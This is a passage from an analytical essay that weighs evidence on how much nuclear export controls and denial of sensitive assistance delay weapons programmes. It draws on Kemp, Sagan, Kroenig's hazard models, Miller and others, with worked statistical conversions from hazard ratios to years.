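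Kemp argues that the basic centrifuge has required much the same skills since the 1960s, while ordinary industry has improved almost everywhere. State-of-the-art techniques became common workshop practice, and he thinks the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. After that, buyers could make what suppliers refused to sell. In the formula, the extra time to replace a refused item falls towards zero, and so does the delay. Because a small plant is also hard to detect, Kemp recommends that governments address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

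However, Kemp does not claim that the delay is zero. Jenkins, who largely agrees with him, notes that Kemp accepts that controls force states to develop the technology themselves and spend time on troubleshooting, and that controls can keep states from building high-performance machines. Kemp argues that controls will not stop a determined state. This could be true whether the delay is one year or eight, so it does not establish how long denial delays a programme.

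### A working machine and a working plant

Union Carbide's figures suggest that the later steps take longer. Its small team needed fifteen months to get a group of centrifuges running, but its analysts allowed five years to build a plant and produce the material for a first weapon, even for an industrial country with blueprints. The first study had identified running large numbers of connected machines as an important part of the time required. Fifteen months is a good measure of how quickly skilled people with a rich sponsor can solve the central technical problem, but it would be several years too short as an estimate of T(not denied).

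Historical averages support the same conclusion. In 2005 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, compiled the record of enrichment and plutonium programmes in many countries, including failed ones. By Sagan's account of its report, eighteen countries had taken an interest in centrifuges and seven had successful production programmes. On average, it took eight years to reach a pilot plant and fourteen to reach production. The two averages may not cover the same countries, so the six-year difference is only a rough guide to how long scaling up takes. Seven successes in eighteen is a much worse record than thirteen unaided successes in twenty. Part of the difference must come from how success is defined, because a country that has developed a centrifuge may never have tried to enrich uranium in quantity.

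Another objection is that the countries suppliers most wanted to stop could not make centrifuges by themselves. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit trade, maintains that this was true of Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, which relied on foreign purchases. Kemp's supporters can reply that a state may buy abroad because buying is quicker, so the purchases alone don't show that it lacked the ability. Iraq's experience supports the presentation to some extent. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, write that the programme Iraq began in the summer of 1987 floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped. Iraq then tested a machine just before the war of January 1991, three and a half years after the programme started.

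Sweden, like France in the 1950s, had no patron but could trade freely in ordinary machinery, so its success is weak evidence about what a country can do when suppliers refuse its orders for machine tools.

### Iran's nineteen years

Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and components from Khan's network in 1987. In February 2003, sixteen years later, it confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. As Wood and colleagues recount, it began testing its first complete group of 164 machines in April 2006 and reported producing minute quantities of low-enriched uranium. The test began nineteen years after Iran received the drawings.

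Union Carbide's schedules allowed seven years for a Y country with American information, which would have given Iran enough material for a weapon in 1994, and nine years for a Z country, which would have done so in 1996. The Pacific Northwest average of fourteen years to production gives 2001, but it is a poor estimate of T(not denied) because some of the programmes it averages had themselves faced export controls. Iran had reached neither milestone by April 2006, so it was at least twelve years late by the first baseline, ten by the second and five by the third.

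Diplomacy accounts for about two of those years, because Iran suspended enrichment during negotiations in November 2003 and resumed it in January 2006. Causes other than supplier denial could account for much of the remaining time. Iran hid the programme for more than fifteen years, and secrecy slows work. Its leaders may not have given the programme much money or urgency in the early years. Its engineers may also have struggled with drawings they had not made and machines they did not fully understand.

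To separate these causes, the analyst would have to know what the programme was waiting for in each year. If it was waiting for a budget in 1995, a blocked shipment of parts that year may not have delayed the plant. If it had the money and staff but no parts, each month's hold-up would have postponed the plant by a month. The published dates do not show which was the case. Comparing a schedule of procurement attempts, refusals and substitutes with the dates on which the government approved each stage would come much closer to answering the question.

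Iran's case does not clearly support either side. Iran had drawings and a black-market supplier but still took nineteen years to run one group of machines, so the Union Carbide figures were far too optimistic for its programme. But in his interview with MIT News, Kemp named only Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their own institutions. If Iran was not held back in the same way, something else must explain its slowness, possibly export controls. Still, Kemp was right that the controls would not stop Iran.

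### Sagan on measuring latency

Sagan, a political scientist, uses "nuclear latency" to mean the time a state would need to build a weapon if it chose to. He objected to scholars who played down export controls on the grounds that dozens of countries could supposedly make a bomb. One count of capable states, by the political scientist Stoll, found 48 in 1992. Its indicators included steel production and electrical capacity, and it used car and radio manufacture as proxies for expertise in explosives and electronics. Stoll assumed that any state could buy uranium.

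By Stoll's criteria, North Korea was not capable of building a bomb in 1992, although it had by then removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor. On a later version by Jo and Gartzke, Trinidad and Tobago was closer to a weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one in 2006. Sagan attributes these odd results to the measures' neglect of enriched uranium and plutonium. The measures may indicate whether a country could eventually build a bomb by itself, but not how soon, because they omit the task most likely to be on the critical path, which is obtaining that material.

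Officials' statements have also been repeated without their conditions. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, mentioned estimates that forty or more countries knew how to produce nuclear weapons, but added that they would need the material. The following year Greenpeace left out the need for material and said he had admitted that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons "in several months".

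Sagan prefers studies that start from the engineering, but he finds fault with those too. In 1977 a team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated that states that already had bomb material needed one year to build a bomb, those with only a reactor needed four, and those with no nuclear facilities needed at least six. For states with only a reactor, the team assumed that a state could build a plant to extract plutonium while it carried out all the remaining steps. Sagan points out that one of those steps was turning the plutonium into metal, which can't start until the plant has produced some. Counting these steps as simultaneous makes the schedule too short.

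Both Wohlstetter's team and Harney's took their durations from American experience. Sagan thinks this could bias Harney's figures either way, because a new programme might be less competent than the American one but might also skip many of its safety and reliability tests. He criticises the Pacific Northwest averages for ignoring that export controls grew stricter over time, so late starters faced obstacles that early ones had not. He also doubts that any general figure can work, because governments differ in how badly they want a weapon and how well they can organise the effort. A list of engineering tasks would not include political factors such as those in Egypt in the 1960s, where President Nasser gave the country's programme little money or priority, partly because an ally of his chief rival ran it.

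Kemp's study looks at enrichment directly, so it avoids the mistake of measuring latency by car factories. Kemp agrees with Sagan that institutions matter, but expects them to hold back only a small subset of future programmes. In those cases, he told MIT News, technology barriers can make the internal weaknesses worse, which implies that denial delays badly run programmes the most. Hymans's view that such programmes gain little from foreign supplies implies that denial delays them the least. Libya supports his view, since it left crates of foreign supplies unopened.

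## Hazard models of sensitive nuclear assistance

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied most of the world's countries, including Libya, from 1945 to 2000. He found that states that received help from a more advanced nuclear country were much likelier to acquire nuclear weapons. He estimated how much likelier they were to get a bomb, not how much sooner they got one, so using his result to calculate the delay from a supplier's refusal to help requires an assumption that his study does not supply.

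### Twelve recipients and nine bombs

Kroenig, a political scientist, uses country-year data, with one record for each state in each year. He codes a state as acquiring nuclear weapons when it first explodes a device or, if it does not test straight away, when it first assembles a weapon it could deliver. Nine states had done so by 2000.

Matthew Kroenig defines sensitive nuclear assistance as help designing or building a weapon, the supply of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He leaves out reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges, missiles and bombers. He included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it, and found twelve recipients.

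| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Bomb by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | no |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, later China | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | no |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | no |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | no |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | no |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | no |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | no |
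| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | no |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | no |

Three of the twelve countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance acquired nuclear weapons (one in four), compared with six of the roughly 144 other countries in the main models (one in 24). This comparison ignores timing. North Korea received help only three years before the data end and tested a device in 2006, after the data end, so its case is censored. A hazard model is the right method here because it can handle countries that had not yet acquired weapons when the data end.

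Kroenig gives four reasons why assistance should help a nuclear programme. A proven design lets engineers skip a stage. Visiting technicians bring know-how that blueprints don't contain, and Chinese technicians in Pakistan stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. Assistance also saves money, since suppliers with a strategic motive often charge little or nothing. Finally, a state that quickly receives a finished plant gives other governments less time to stop the project through persuasion, threats or bombing. This last reason concerns whether a programme survives at least as much as how fast it progresses.

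### How a Cox model works

The hazard of an event is the rate at which it happens among those to whom it has not happened yet. If a hundred states have no bomb and two of them can be expected to get one in the coming year, the hazard is 2 per cent a year. Kroenig used a model devised by the statistician David Cox, which writes each country's hazard as a product:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

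The first factor, h₀(t), is the baseline hazard, the rate for a country whose x's are all zero. It can vary over time in any way. The variable x₁ is 1 for a country that has received help and 0 for one that has not, and the other x's stand for income, rivalries and so on. The analyst estimates each coefficient b from the data, and exp(b) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power b. The hazard ratio for help is the hazard of a country that has received it divided by the hazard of a country that has not but is otherwise the same. The other factors cancel, so the ratio equals exp(b₁).

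The model assumes that this ratio stays the same over time. *Survival Analysis Part II* (Bradburn, Clark and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, calls this the model's key assumption and advises analysts to check it.

It may seem odd that anyone can estimate the ratio without knowing the baseline. A small version done by hand shows how, using the programme dates of Jo and Gartzke and Kroenig's dates for assistance. Each time a country gets the bomb, list every country that had a programme but no bomb that year. In 1964 there were four. China and Israel had received help, and India and Sweden had not. Suppose help multiplies the hazard by r. Given that one of the four succeeded, the chance that it was a recipient is

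2r·h₀ / (2r·h₀ + 2·h₀) = 2r / (2r + 2)

The baseline has cancelled. All that remains is a question about who succeeded, given who was trying.

| Bomb | Trying, had received help | Trying, had not | Chance of a recipient if help makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1960 | China, Israel | France, Sweden, Yugoslavia | 40% |
| China, 1964 | China, Israel | India, Sweden | 50% |
| Israel, 1967 | Israel | Sweden, Taiwan | 33% |
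| India, 1974 | Pakistan | India, Iran, Iraq, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan | 14% |
| South Africa, 1979 | Brazil, Iraq, Pakistan | Argentina, South Africa | 60% |
| Pakistan, 1990 | Brazil, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan | Argentina, North Korea | 67% |

The table omits the American, Soviet and British bombs because no country had received help before 1958, so those cases can't be used to estimate its effect. If help made no difference, the expected number of recipients among the six successes would be 2.6, the total of the last column. The actual number was three. The best-fitting r, which makes the expected number exactly three, is about 1.3. With only six events, the 95 per cent interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from roughly 0.2 to 7, so help could have slowed programmes down or speeded them up a great deal.

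This example illustrates the method but does not replicate Kroenig's study. His model for countries with programmes has eight control variables and uses 398 country-years, more than these programme dates supply, and it gives a ratio of 4.4. At that ratio, the small version would predict between four and five recipients among the six. Controls can raise an estimate in this way if they already predict success for the countries that succeeded without assistance.

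### What Kroenig found

The coefficients and standard errors below are Kroenig's, and the ratios and intervals are calculated from them. A standard error measures how uncertain a coefficient is, and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the coefficient.

| Countries compared | Coefficient (standard error) | Hazard ratio | Increase in risk | 95% interval for the ratio |
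|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 countries, no controls | 3.323 (0.951) | 27.7 | 2,674% | 4.3 to 179 |
| 156 countries, eight controls | 2.093 (0.641) | 8.1 | 711% | 2.3 to 28 |
| 18 countries with programmes, eight controls | 1.478 (0.694) | 4.4 | 338% | 1.1 to 17 |
| 48 countries, matched | 2.552 (1.029) | 12.8 | 1,183% | 1.7 to 96 |

Adding the controls cuts the ratio from 28 to 8, so much of the raw difference reflects the kind of country that receives help. Restricting the comparison to countries with weapons programmes then roughly halves the ratio. The third row is closest to a delay estimate, because only a state that is trying to build a weapon can be delayed. The 711 per cent figure comes from a sample in which most countries never tried, so it may partly reflect which states wanted a bomb.

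Suppliers did not choose their customers at random, so Kroenig also estimated the effect on matched data. Before matching, 75 per cent of country-years with assistance were above his threshold of industrial capacity, against 23 per cent of those without. The shares involving long-running rivalries were 76 and 27 per cent. He paired each assisted country-year with the most similar unassisted one, using some unassisted country-years more than once. This left 280 observations and brought the shares within three percentage points of each other on both measures. Kroenig reports an increase in risk of more than 1,200 per cent, slightly more than the published coefficient implies, and infers that the unmatched estimate was if anything too low. That inference is weak because the matched estimate's interval, from 1.7 to 96, contains the unmatched estimate and almost any other plausible value. He offers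 the matching only as an extra check, because methodologists disagree about how to apply it to data that follow the same countries over time.

Industrial capacity has a much larger hazard ratio than assistance. A country meets the industrial threshold if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Meeting it multiplies the hazard by about 31 in the full sample and 26 among countries with programmes. Kroenig takes the results for assistance and industrial capacity together as evidence that the ability to build a bomb explains who gets one better than the desire for one does.

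Help with research or power reactors, by contrast, had a negative coefficient in every model that Kroenig tried, and the coefficient was statistically significant in some. He suggests that governments may have accepted civilian help in exchange for giving up the weapons option, as the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty intended. His positive result covers only help with enrichment, reprocessing, bomb material and bomb design, so an analyst can't extend it to nuclear trade in general.

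### How firm the estimate is

Kroenig used different dates for when states acquired weapons, left out the controls one at a time, and added his assistance variable to the models in two earlier studies. The result held each time, and also when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan from the data.

When he removed any two of those three, the effect was no longer statistically significant. He considers this unsurprising, because only one assisted success is then left. His reply is fair, but it also means that the main finding of a study of 5,901 country-years depends on three countries. The same three made up the assisted group in the earlier comparison of programme lengths, where help appeared to make no difference or to slow programmes down.

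The model for the 18 countries is also weak because it estimates nine coefficients from at most nine acquisitions. With so little data for each coefficient, a small change in the controls can greatly change the other coefficients, and the 95 per cent interval is only approximate. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler report, in replication data for the article *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, that broader measures of state capacity overturn the finding.

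### From a hazard ratio to years

None of these models yields a number of years. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) explain in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* that Cox's model requires no assumption about how the baseline hazard changes over time. But the baseline determines how long a country would need without help, and researchers can't recover it from the hazard ratio alone. Medical researchers have the same problem. According to *Treatment effect measures for culture conversion endpoints in phase IIb tuberculosis treatment*, a hazard ratio above 1 implies a faster event but doesn't give the reduction in time.

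According to Bradburn and colleagues, statisticians can estimate the baseline hazard after fitting a Cox model, or they can use a model that gives the baseline a definite shape, which makes it easy to predict waiting times. Kroenig also ran a model of the second kind, the Weibull, but reports only that its results were virtually identical to those of his Cox model. He gives no baseline from either model.

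Converting a hazard ratio into years requires assuming a baseline hazard. The following arithmetic is illustrative and is not Kroenig's. Suppose an unassisted programme has a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year. Its average wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years. With help, the hazard is 4.38 times as high, or 21.9 per cent a year, and the average wait falls by 15.4 years to 4.6 years.

This apparent delay is large but very uncertain, even if the 5 per cent is taken as exact. At the lower end of the 95 per cent interval, the ratio is about 1.1 and the assisted wait is 17.8 years, a gap of only about 2 years. At the upper end, the ratio is about 17 and the assisted wait is 1.2 years, a gap of about 19 years, which is nearly the whole unassisted wait.

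The assumed 5 per cent a year is very uncertain. Hymans's list of projects contains ten successes in 212 years of effort, or 4.7 per cent a year, so the assumption is at least plausible. But the seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded at 13 per cent a year, and the ten later ones at 1.9 per cent. These rates mix assisted and unassisted projects, so they indicate only a rough scale. The table shows the same conversion for each rate, and then for a hazard that rises over time with the 20-year wait unchanged.

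| Assumed baseline hazard | Average wait without help | With help (ratio 4.38) | Gap | Gap at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 13% a year | 7.6 years | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 0.8 and 7.1 |
| Constant, 5% a year | 20 years | 4.6 years | 15.4 years | 2.2 and 18.8 |
| Constant, 1.9% a year | 53 years | 12.1 years | 40.9 years | 5.9 and 49.9 |
| Rising in proportion to time | 20 years | 9.6 years | 10.4 years | 1.1 and 15.2 |
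| Rising with the square of time | 20 years | 12.2 years | 7.8 years | 0.8 and 12.2 |

For a constant hazard the rule is

gap = (1 − 1/hazard ratio) × average wait without help

With a ratio of 4.38, the bracket is 0.77. The study therefore implies that help saves about three-quarters of the wait, but the length of that wait has to come from another source. The large percentages matter less than they seem to, because help can't save more time than the programme would have taken. Replacing the 338 per cent increase with the matched figure of 1,183 per cent raises the gap only from 15.4 years to 18.4, though the effect of an error in the baseline isn't limited in this way.

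The last two rows of the table are more realistic. A constant hazard means a programme is as likely to produce a bomb in its first year as in its fifteenth, which can't be right for a project that has to build a plant first. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, help divides the average wait by the square root of the hazard ratio, and if it rises with the square of time, by the cube root. The more the chance of success is concentrated around an expected date, as in an engineering schedule, the fewer years a given hazard ratio represents. The steepest hazard in the table gives half the gap in years that the constant hazard does, with the same hazard ratio and average wait without help.

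Even with the baseline settled, the estimated delay depends on how the analyst summarises the waits. At a constant baseline of 5 per cent a year, assistance cuts the median wait from 13.9 years to 3.2. This gap of 10.7 years is smaller than the 15.4-year gap between the average waits because a few very long waits raise the averages. Bartlett and colleagues suggest reporting the difference in the chance of the event by a chosen date, or in the average time without the event up to that date. By the tenth year, 39 per cent of unassisted programmes and 89 per cent of assisted ones would have a bomb. Over the first twenty years, a programme would spend an average of 12.6 years without a bomb if unassisted and 4.5 if assisted, a gap of 8.1 years. A government deciding how long it can rely on a refusal would probably find the ten-year chances more useful than the averages, though calculating them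 still requires a baseline.

The baseline also differs between countries. If it is 5 per cent for an industrial state, Kroenig's ratio of 26 implies 0.19 per cent for an otherwise identical state below the industrial threshold. The conversion then gives that state a wait of 529 years without help and 121 with it, so refusal would cause a "delay" of 408 years. No programme lasts that long, so the sensible reading is that such a state would almost certainly fail either way, and that years are the wrong measure of the refusal's effect.

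The hazard of getting a bomb also does not distinguish a slow programme from an abandoned one. If help shortened no programme but made governments less likely to give up, Kroenig's ratio could still be above 1, depending on how the data treat countries after they stop trying. Converting it to years would then give a time saving where there was none.

### Once assisted, always assisted

Kroenig's assistance variable switches from 0 to 1 in the first year a state receives sensitive help and stays at 1. Because it has only two values, it hides differences in how much help states received, and a reprocessing contract counts for as much as Libya's enrichment plant and bomb design together. For example, Kroenig describes Egypt as a country that failed to find substantial foreign help and never got the bomb, but codes it as a recipient from 1980 because of French reprocessing assistance.

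Kroenig counts Pakistan as assisted from 1974, when France began to help with reprocessing. But Pakistan's bomb came through enrichment, and he dates Chinese help with that to 1981 to 1986. The time from first assistance to the bomb is sixteen years if counted from 1974 and nine if counted from 1981.

China counts as assisted when it tested a bomb in 1964. But according to the Wilson Center's *Between Aid and Restriction*, the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960, and the Soviet Union never sent the model of a bomb it had promised. By Kroenig's dates, all three assisted countries that got the bomb did so after sensitive assistance had ended. He dates French help to Israel up to 1965 and the first Israeli weapon to 1967, and Chinese help to Pakistan up to 1986 and the first Pakistani weapon to 1990.

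If he had counted a country as assisted only while help was arriving, there would have been no assisted successes and no positive effect to estimate. Continuing to count it as assisted after help ends is reasonable, because the plant and the people trained to run it remain when the supplier leaves. But this means the ratio compares states that had received help at some point with states that never had. Because no country in the data returns from assisted to unassisted, the model cannot estimate the effect of cutting off a programme that has already received part of what it needs.

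## Whether the assistance findings measure denial

Kroenig's result shows the effect of denial only if three conditions hold. The help must have caused the recipients' success, and suppliers must have refused the states that went without help. Refusal must also make a bomb less likely or slower by as much as help makes it more likely or quicker, which won't be true if a state can buy a substitute or if the help did harm.

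The second condition matters because a programme without help may still be able to buy what it needs at the market price. The difference between help and refusal therefore has two parts:

T(refused) − T(helped) = [T(refused) − T(free sale)] + [T(free sale) − T(helped)]

The first bracket is the delay from supplier denial, and the second is the value of a patron.

Suppose a programme would take six years with help, nine without help if it could buy freely, and fifteen if suppliers refused to sell to it. Denial then delays it by six years. A researcher compares helped programmes with unhelped ones. If all the unhelped programmes could buy freely, the gap is three years, and none of it comes from denial. If suppliers refused one in five of them, the unhelped average is 10.2 years and the gap is 4.2 years. If suppliers refused them all, the gap is nine years, which overstates the delay from denial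 by three years.

### What "unassisted" covers

Kroenig codes six states as having built the bomb without sensitive assistance: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, India and South Africa. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She concludes that nuclear trade contributed to varying degrees to all of these programmes except the American and British ones. Those two countries had worked together during the war, so none of the six is a clear example of a state that had to build the bomb alone.

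India had the most help of this kind. Homi Bhabha, who led its nuclear programme, let each supplier know that others were interested. Britain provided the design of India's first research reactor in 1955. Canada and the United States agreed to supply a second, and an American firm helped design a reprocessing plant. Gheorghe judges that the Canadian reactor and the American reprocessing technology were essential to producing the plutonium in India's 1974 device.

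Kroenig does not list India as a recipient, although his definition of assistance includes help with building a reprocessing plant. Adding India would strengthen the association he finds between assistance and building a bomb. If timing is ignored, three of his 12 recipients built a bomb, compared with six of about 144 other countries, which makes recipients six times as likely to have built one. With India counted as a recipient, the figures would be four of 13 and five of about 143, and recipients would be almost nine times as likely. But the change would also remove one of the few unassisted successes that could show how long a programme takes without help.

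Kroenig's assisted group includes some states that faced refusals. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists five countries where the United States opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology in the 1970s: Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In every case the United States prevented the sale at least in part or obtained stricter safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. Kroenig codes four of the five as having received assistance by 2000.

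| State | Kroenig's coding | What suppliers did |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | unassisted | The United States restricted nuclear cooperation in 1946 |
| India | unassisted | Britain, Canada and the United States supplied reactor technology |
| Romania | unassisted | The Soviet Union held back power reactors; Britain agreed in 1966 to sell a research reactor |
| South Korea | unassisted | France withdrew its offer of a reprocessing plant under American pressure |
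| Pakistan | assisted from 1974 | France cancelled a reprocessing plant in 1977; Pakistan bought parts for enrichment elsewhere |

Most of the other unassisted countries never tried to build a bomb. A government that never ordered an enrichment plant went without one, but no supplier refused it. To study denial directly, a researcher would need a record of what each state asked for, whom it asked, what the answer was and whether it then found another seller. Even that record would miss orders that states never placed because they expected a refusal.

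### How suppliers choose their customers

Suppliers also choose whom to help, and they may choose states that would have done well anyway. In Gheorghe's account, sellers compete for market share, so a buyer with money and other offers gets better terms. India got a better financial package from Washington than Moscow would have given it, partly by inviting the Soviet leaders to visit in 1955. A government that can bargain this well may also be good at running a nuclear programme.

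Kroenig's matching deals with part of this problem, because industrial capacity, rivalries and the other traits he matched on cannot explain much of the remaining difference in success. It cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as the skill of a laboratory's staff or a leader's determination.

Such a trait would have to be strong, though not implausibly so, to account for the whole result. If able programmes were five times as likely as others to succeed in any given year, and made up 80 per cent of helped programmes but 20 per cent of unhelped ones, the helped group would have 2.3 times the other group's hazard even if the help had no effect. Adjusting for this difference would reduce Kroenig's ratio of 4.4 for countries with weapons programmes to about 1.9. If able programmes were ten times as likely to succeed and the shares were 90 and 10 per cent, the trait would account for the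 entire ratio.

The bias could also run the other way. Suppose an able state needs eight years alone and a weak one needs fourteen, but they look the same in the available data. A supplier helps only the weak state and cuts its time to ten years. Comparing the two states would then suggest that help added two years, even though it saved the weak state four.

Suppliers may well know things about recipients that are missing from the data. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a mathematical model of why governments help states that might want a bomb. In the model, assistance shortens the time to a weapon but also reveals how competent the recipient is, which the donor uses to decide what else to offer. If real donors behave this way, the amount of help a state receives depends partly on its ability. Better matching on published statistics would not solve this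 problem, but studying refusals made for reasons unrelated to the programme's prospects would avoid much of it.

### Reactors, agreements and the start of a programme

Civilian help may affect whether a state starts a weapons programme as well as how long the programme takes. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann found that states with more peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. When he separated the agreements by type, those on nuclear energy were also associated with a higher likelihood of pursuit.

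Miller looked instead at power reactors that countries had built or were building. To study the start of weapons programmes, he used one record per country per year from 1954 to 2000 and took the programme dates from an updated version of Singh and Way's dates.

| Measure | No energy programme | Energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
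| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Yearly chance of American sanctions during a weapons programme | 8.9% | 29% |

The result for starting a programme reverses when reactors under construction are included. The energy group's rate of 0.51 per cent represents four starts in 780 country-years, and the whole sample had only fifteen starts. One of the four was Iran, where work on the reactor had stopped by the time the weapons programme began.

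Miller ran nine regressions, using three measures of energy programmes and three sets of controls. Seven of the coefficients were negative, and none of the nine was distinguishable from zero at the 95 per cent level. With controls for wealth and industry, having a reactor in operation or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power because countries rarely start weapons programmes, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

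Miller's result for finishing a bomb is just as fragile, because it depends on how he codes North Korea. An international consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped the next year, and Miller counts the country as having no energy programme. Counting it as having one raises the success rate for countries with energy programmes from 44 to 50 per cent and lowers the rate for those without from 38 to 29 per cent. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, countries without energy programmes did better however he classified North Korea.

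Fuhrmann found a link that Miller did not because the two counted different things as help. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which sought weapons by the dates Miller uses. These are five of the seven countries in Miller's table that pursued a bomb without an energy programme. An agreement can bring training or a research reactor, so it may have helped them even though no power station followed. A government may also have signed one because it already wanted nuclear technology for military reasons.

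Neither study provides much evidence about delay. If civilian agreements encourage governments to start programmes, withholding them might prevent a programme or postpone its start. That would be a benefit, but it would not show how much denial lengthens a programme once a government has decided to build a bomb.

### Help that holds a programme back

Montgomery (2013) argued in *Stop Helping Me*, a chapter in a book on the spread of nuclear energy, that nuclear assistance can impede a nuclear programme. For any programme where he is right, the delay from denial is negative, meaning that a supplier's refusal to help would bring the bomb closer.

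This could happen in at least two ways. First, Hymans argues that badly run programmes gain little from foreign supplies and may suffer from them. Second, Miller points out that an energy programme exposes a country to scrutiny. It requires regular purchases from foreign firms, which give intelligence agencies people and shipments to watch, and it usually brings inspectors. He tested this on sixty declassified American assessments of fifteen countries' weapons programmes. The assessments underestimated the programme 15 per cent of the time when the country had a reactor operating or under construction, and 52 per cent when it did not. He warns that governments do not declassify documents at random.

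As the table shows, states pursuing weapons were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had an energy programme. Miller thinks sanctions may lengthen a weapons programme but does not estimate by how long. His evidence is about power reactors, so it gives Montgomery's conclusion less support in the case of a secret gift of centrifuges, which could speed up a programme without attracting inspectors.

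Suppliers can also use trade to restrain a buyer. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) examines how governments decided whether to join non-proliferation agreements. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers made joining a condition of nuclear assistance, and Gibbons finds that the offer helped persuade states to join. She uses case studies, which show how the bargain worked but don't estimate how many years it delayed a programme.

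Sweden's experience, as Miller tells it, illustrates how American supply made a bomb harder to build. In the late 1940s Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme partly to make plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and diverting them to military work would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Officials then found that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense, but the United States would supply the fuel and require inspections.

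Taiwan faced the same pressure more openly. At a meeting in 1977, most of its officials said it had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. If Washington had refused to sell reactors and fuel from the start, it could not have threatened to cut them off. For Sweden and Taiwan, the alternative to refusal was supply with conditions, which quite possibly held back a weapon more than refusal would have.

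### Governments that never start

Studies of active programmes also leave out governments that outside pressure deterred from starting one. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this makes sanctions look much less effective than they are. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the American threat credible. Leaders who depended on the United States for trade or protection could foresee the consequences of a weapons programme and did not begin one. The governments that went ahead were insulated, inward-looking ones with less to lose. Sanctions rarely stopped them, so the recorded success rate is low.

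Suppose twenty governments want a bomb, and fifteen of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters all fifteen. The other five start programmes and are sanctioned, and one of them stops. A researcher who looks only at sanctioned programmes finds a success rate of one in five, although sanctions and the threat of them prevented sixteen of twenty possible bombs.

Miller supports the argument with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries had started weapons programmes before the threat became credible and gave them up in the late 1970s. Petrovics (2021) reads the wider research similarly in *The Right Tool*, concluding that sanctions and military force fail more often than not but may discourage other states that are considering a programme.

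The weak point is that a government deterred from seeking nuclear weapons looks the same as one that never wanted them. Japan, for instance, had an American security guarantee and a public opposed to nuclear weapons, and Miller concedes in his later article that these influences are hard to separate from Japan's fear of losing nuclear trade. Sanctions also cover more than supplier denial, since they can cut off aid, loans and ordinary commerce.

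Even so, delay figures also leave out countries that never started a programme. Gheorghe reports that Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders in 1967 that his country did not intend to build nuclear weapons because it could not, but probably would if it could. Romania never had a dedicated weapons programme, so a study of programme lengths has no start date for it. A shortage of technology may have postponed a Romanian bomb for decades without increasing the average programme length.

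Including such states could change an estimate greatly. Suppose refusal would have delayed the fifteen dependent governments by ten years each and the five insulated ones by two. The average over all twenty is eight years, but a study of active programmes would find two. The eight-year figure is better for judging what a standing policy of refusal achieves across all the states that might want a bomb, while the two-year figure is better for estimating the delay to a government that has already decided to defy the suppliers.

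### Thirty predictors and few predictions

A delay estimate for a new case is a prediction, so it matters whether the statistical models predict well. According to Miller, scholars have linked more than thirty variables to proliferation with apparent statistical significance. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested such variables and found that most do not strongly explain the existing pattern and that even fewer improve predictions. He concludes that the literature's findings are more tentative than scholars usually realise. Solingen, replying to Bell in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, agrees and says that Bell's results match those of other experts.

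The test that matters here is out-of-sample prediction, in which the researcher estimates a model from some of the cases and then uses it to predict the others. This exposes models that fit the original cases by picking up chance patterns in them. Researchers who try 200 irrelevant variables, for example, should expect about ten to look significant at the 5 per cent level, but few of those would help predict new cases.

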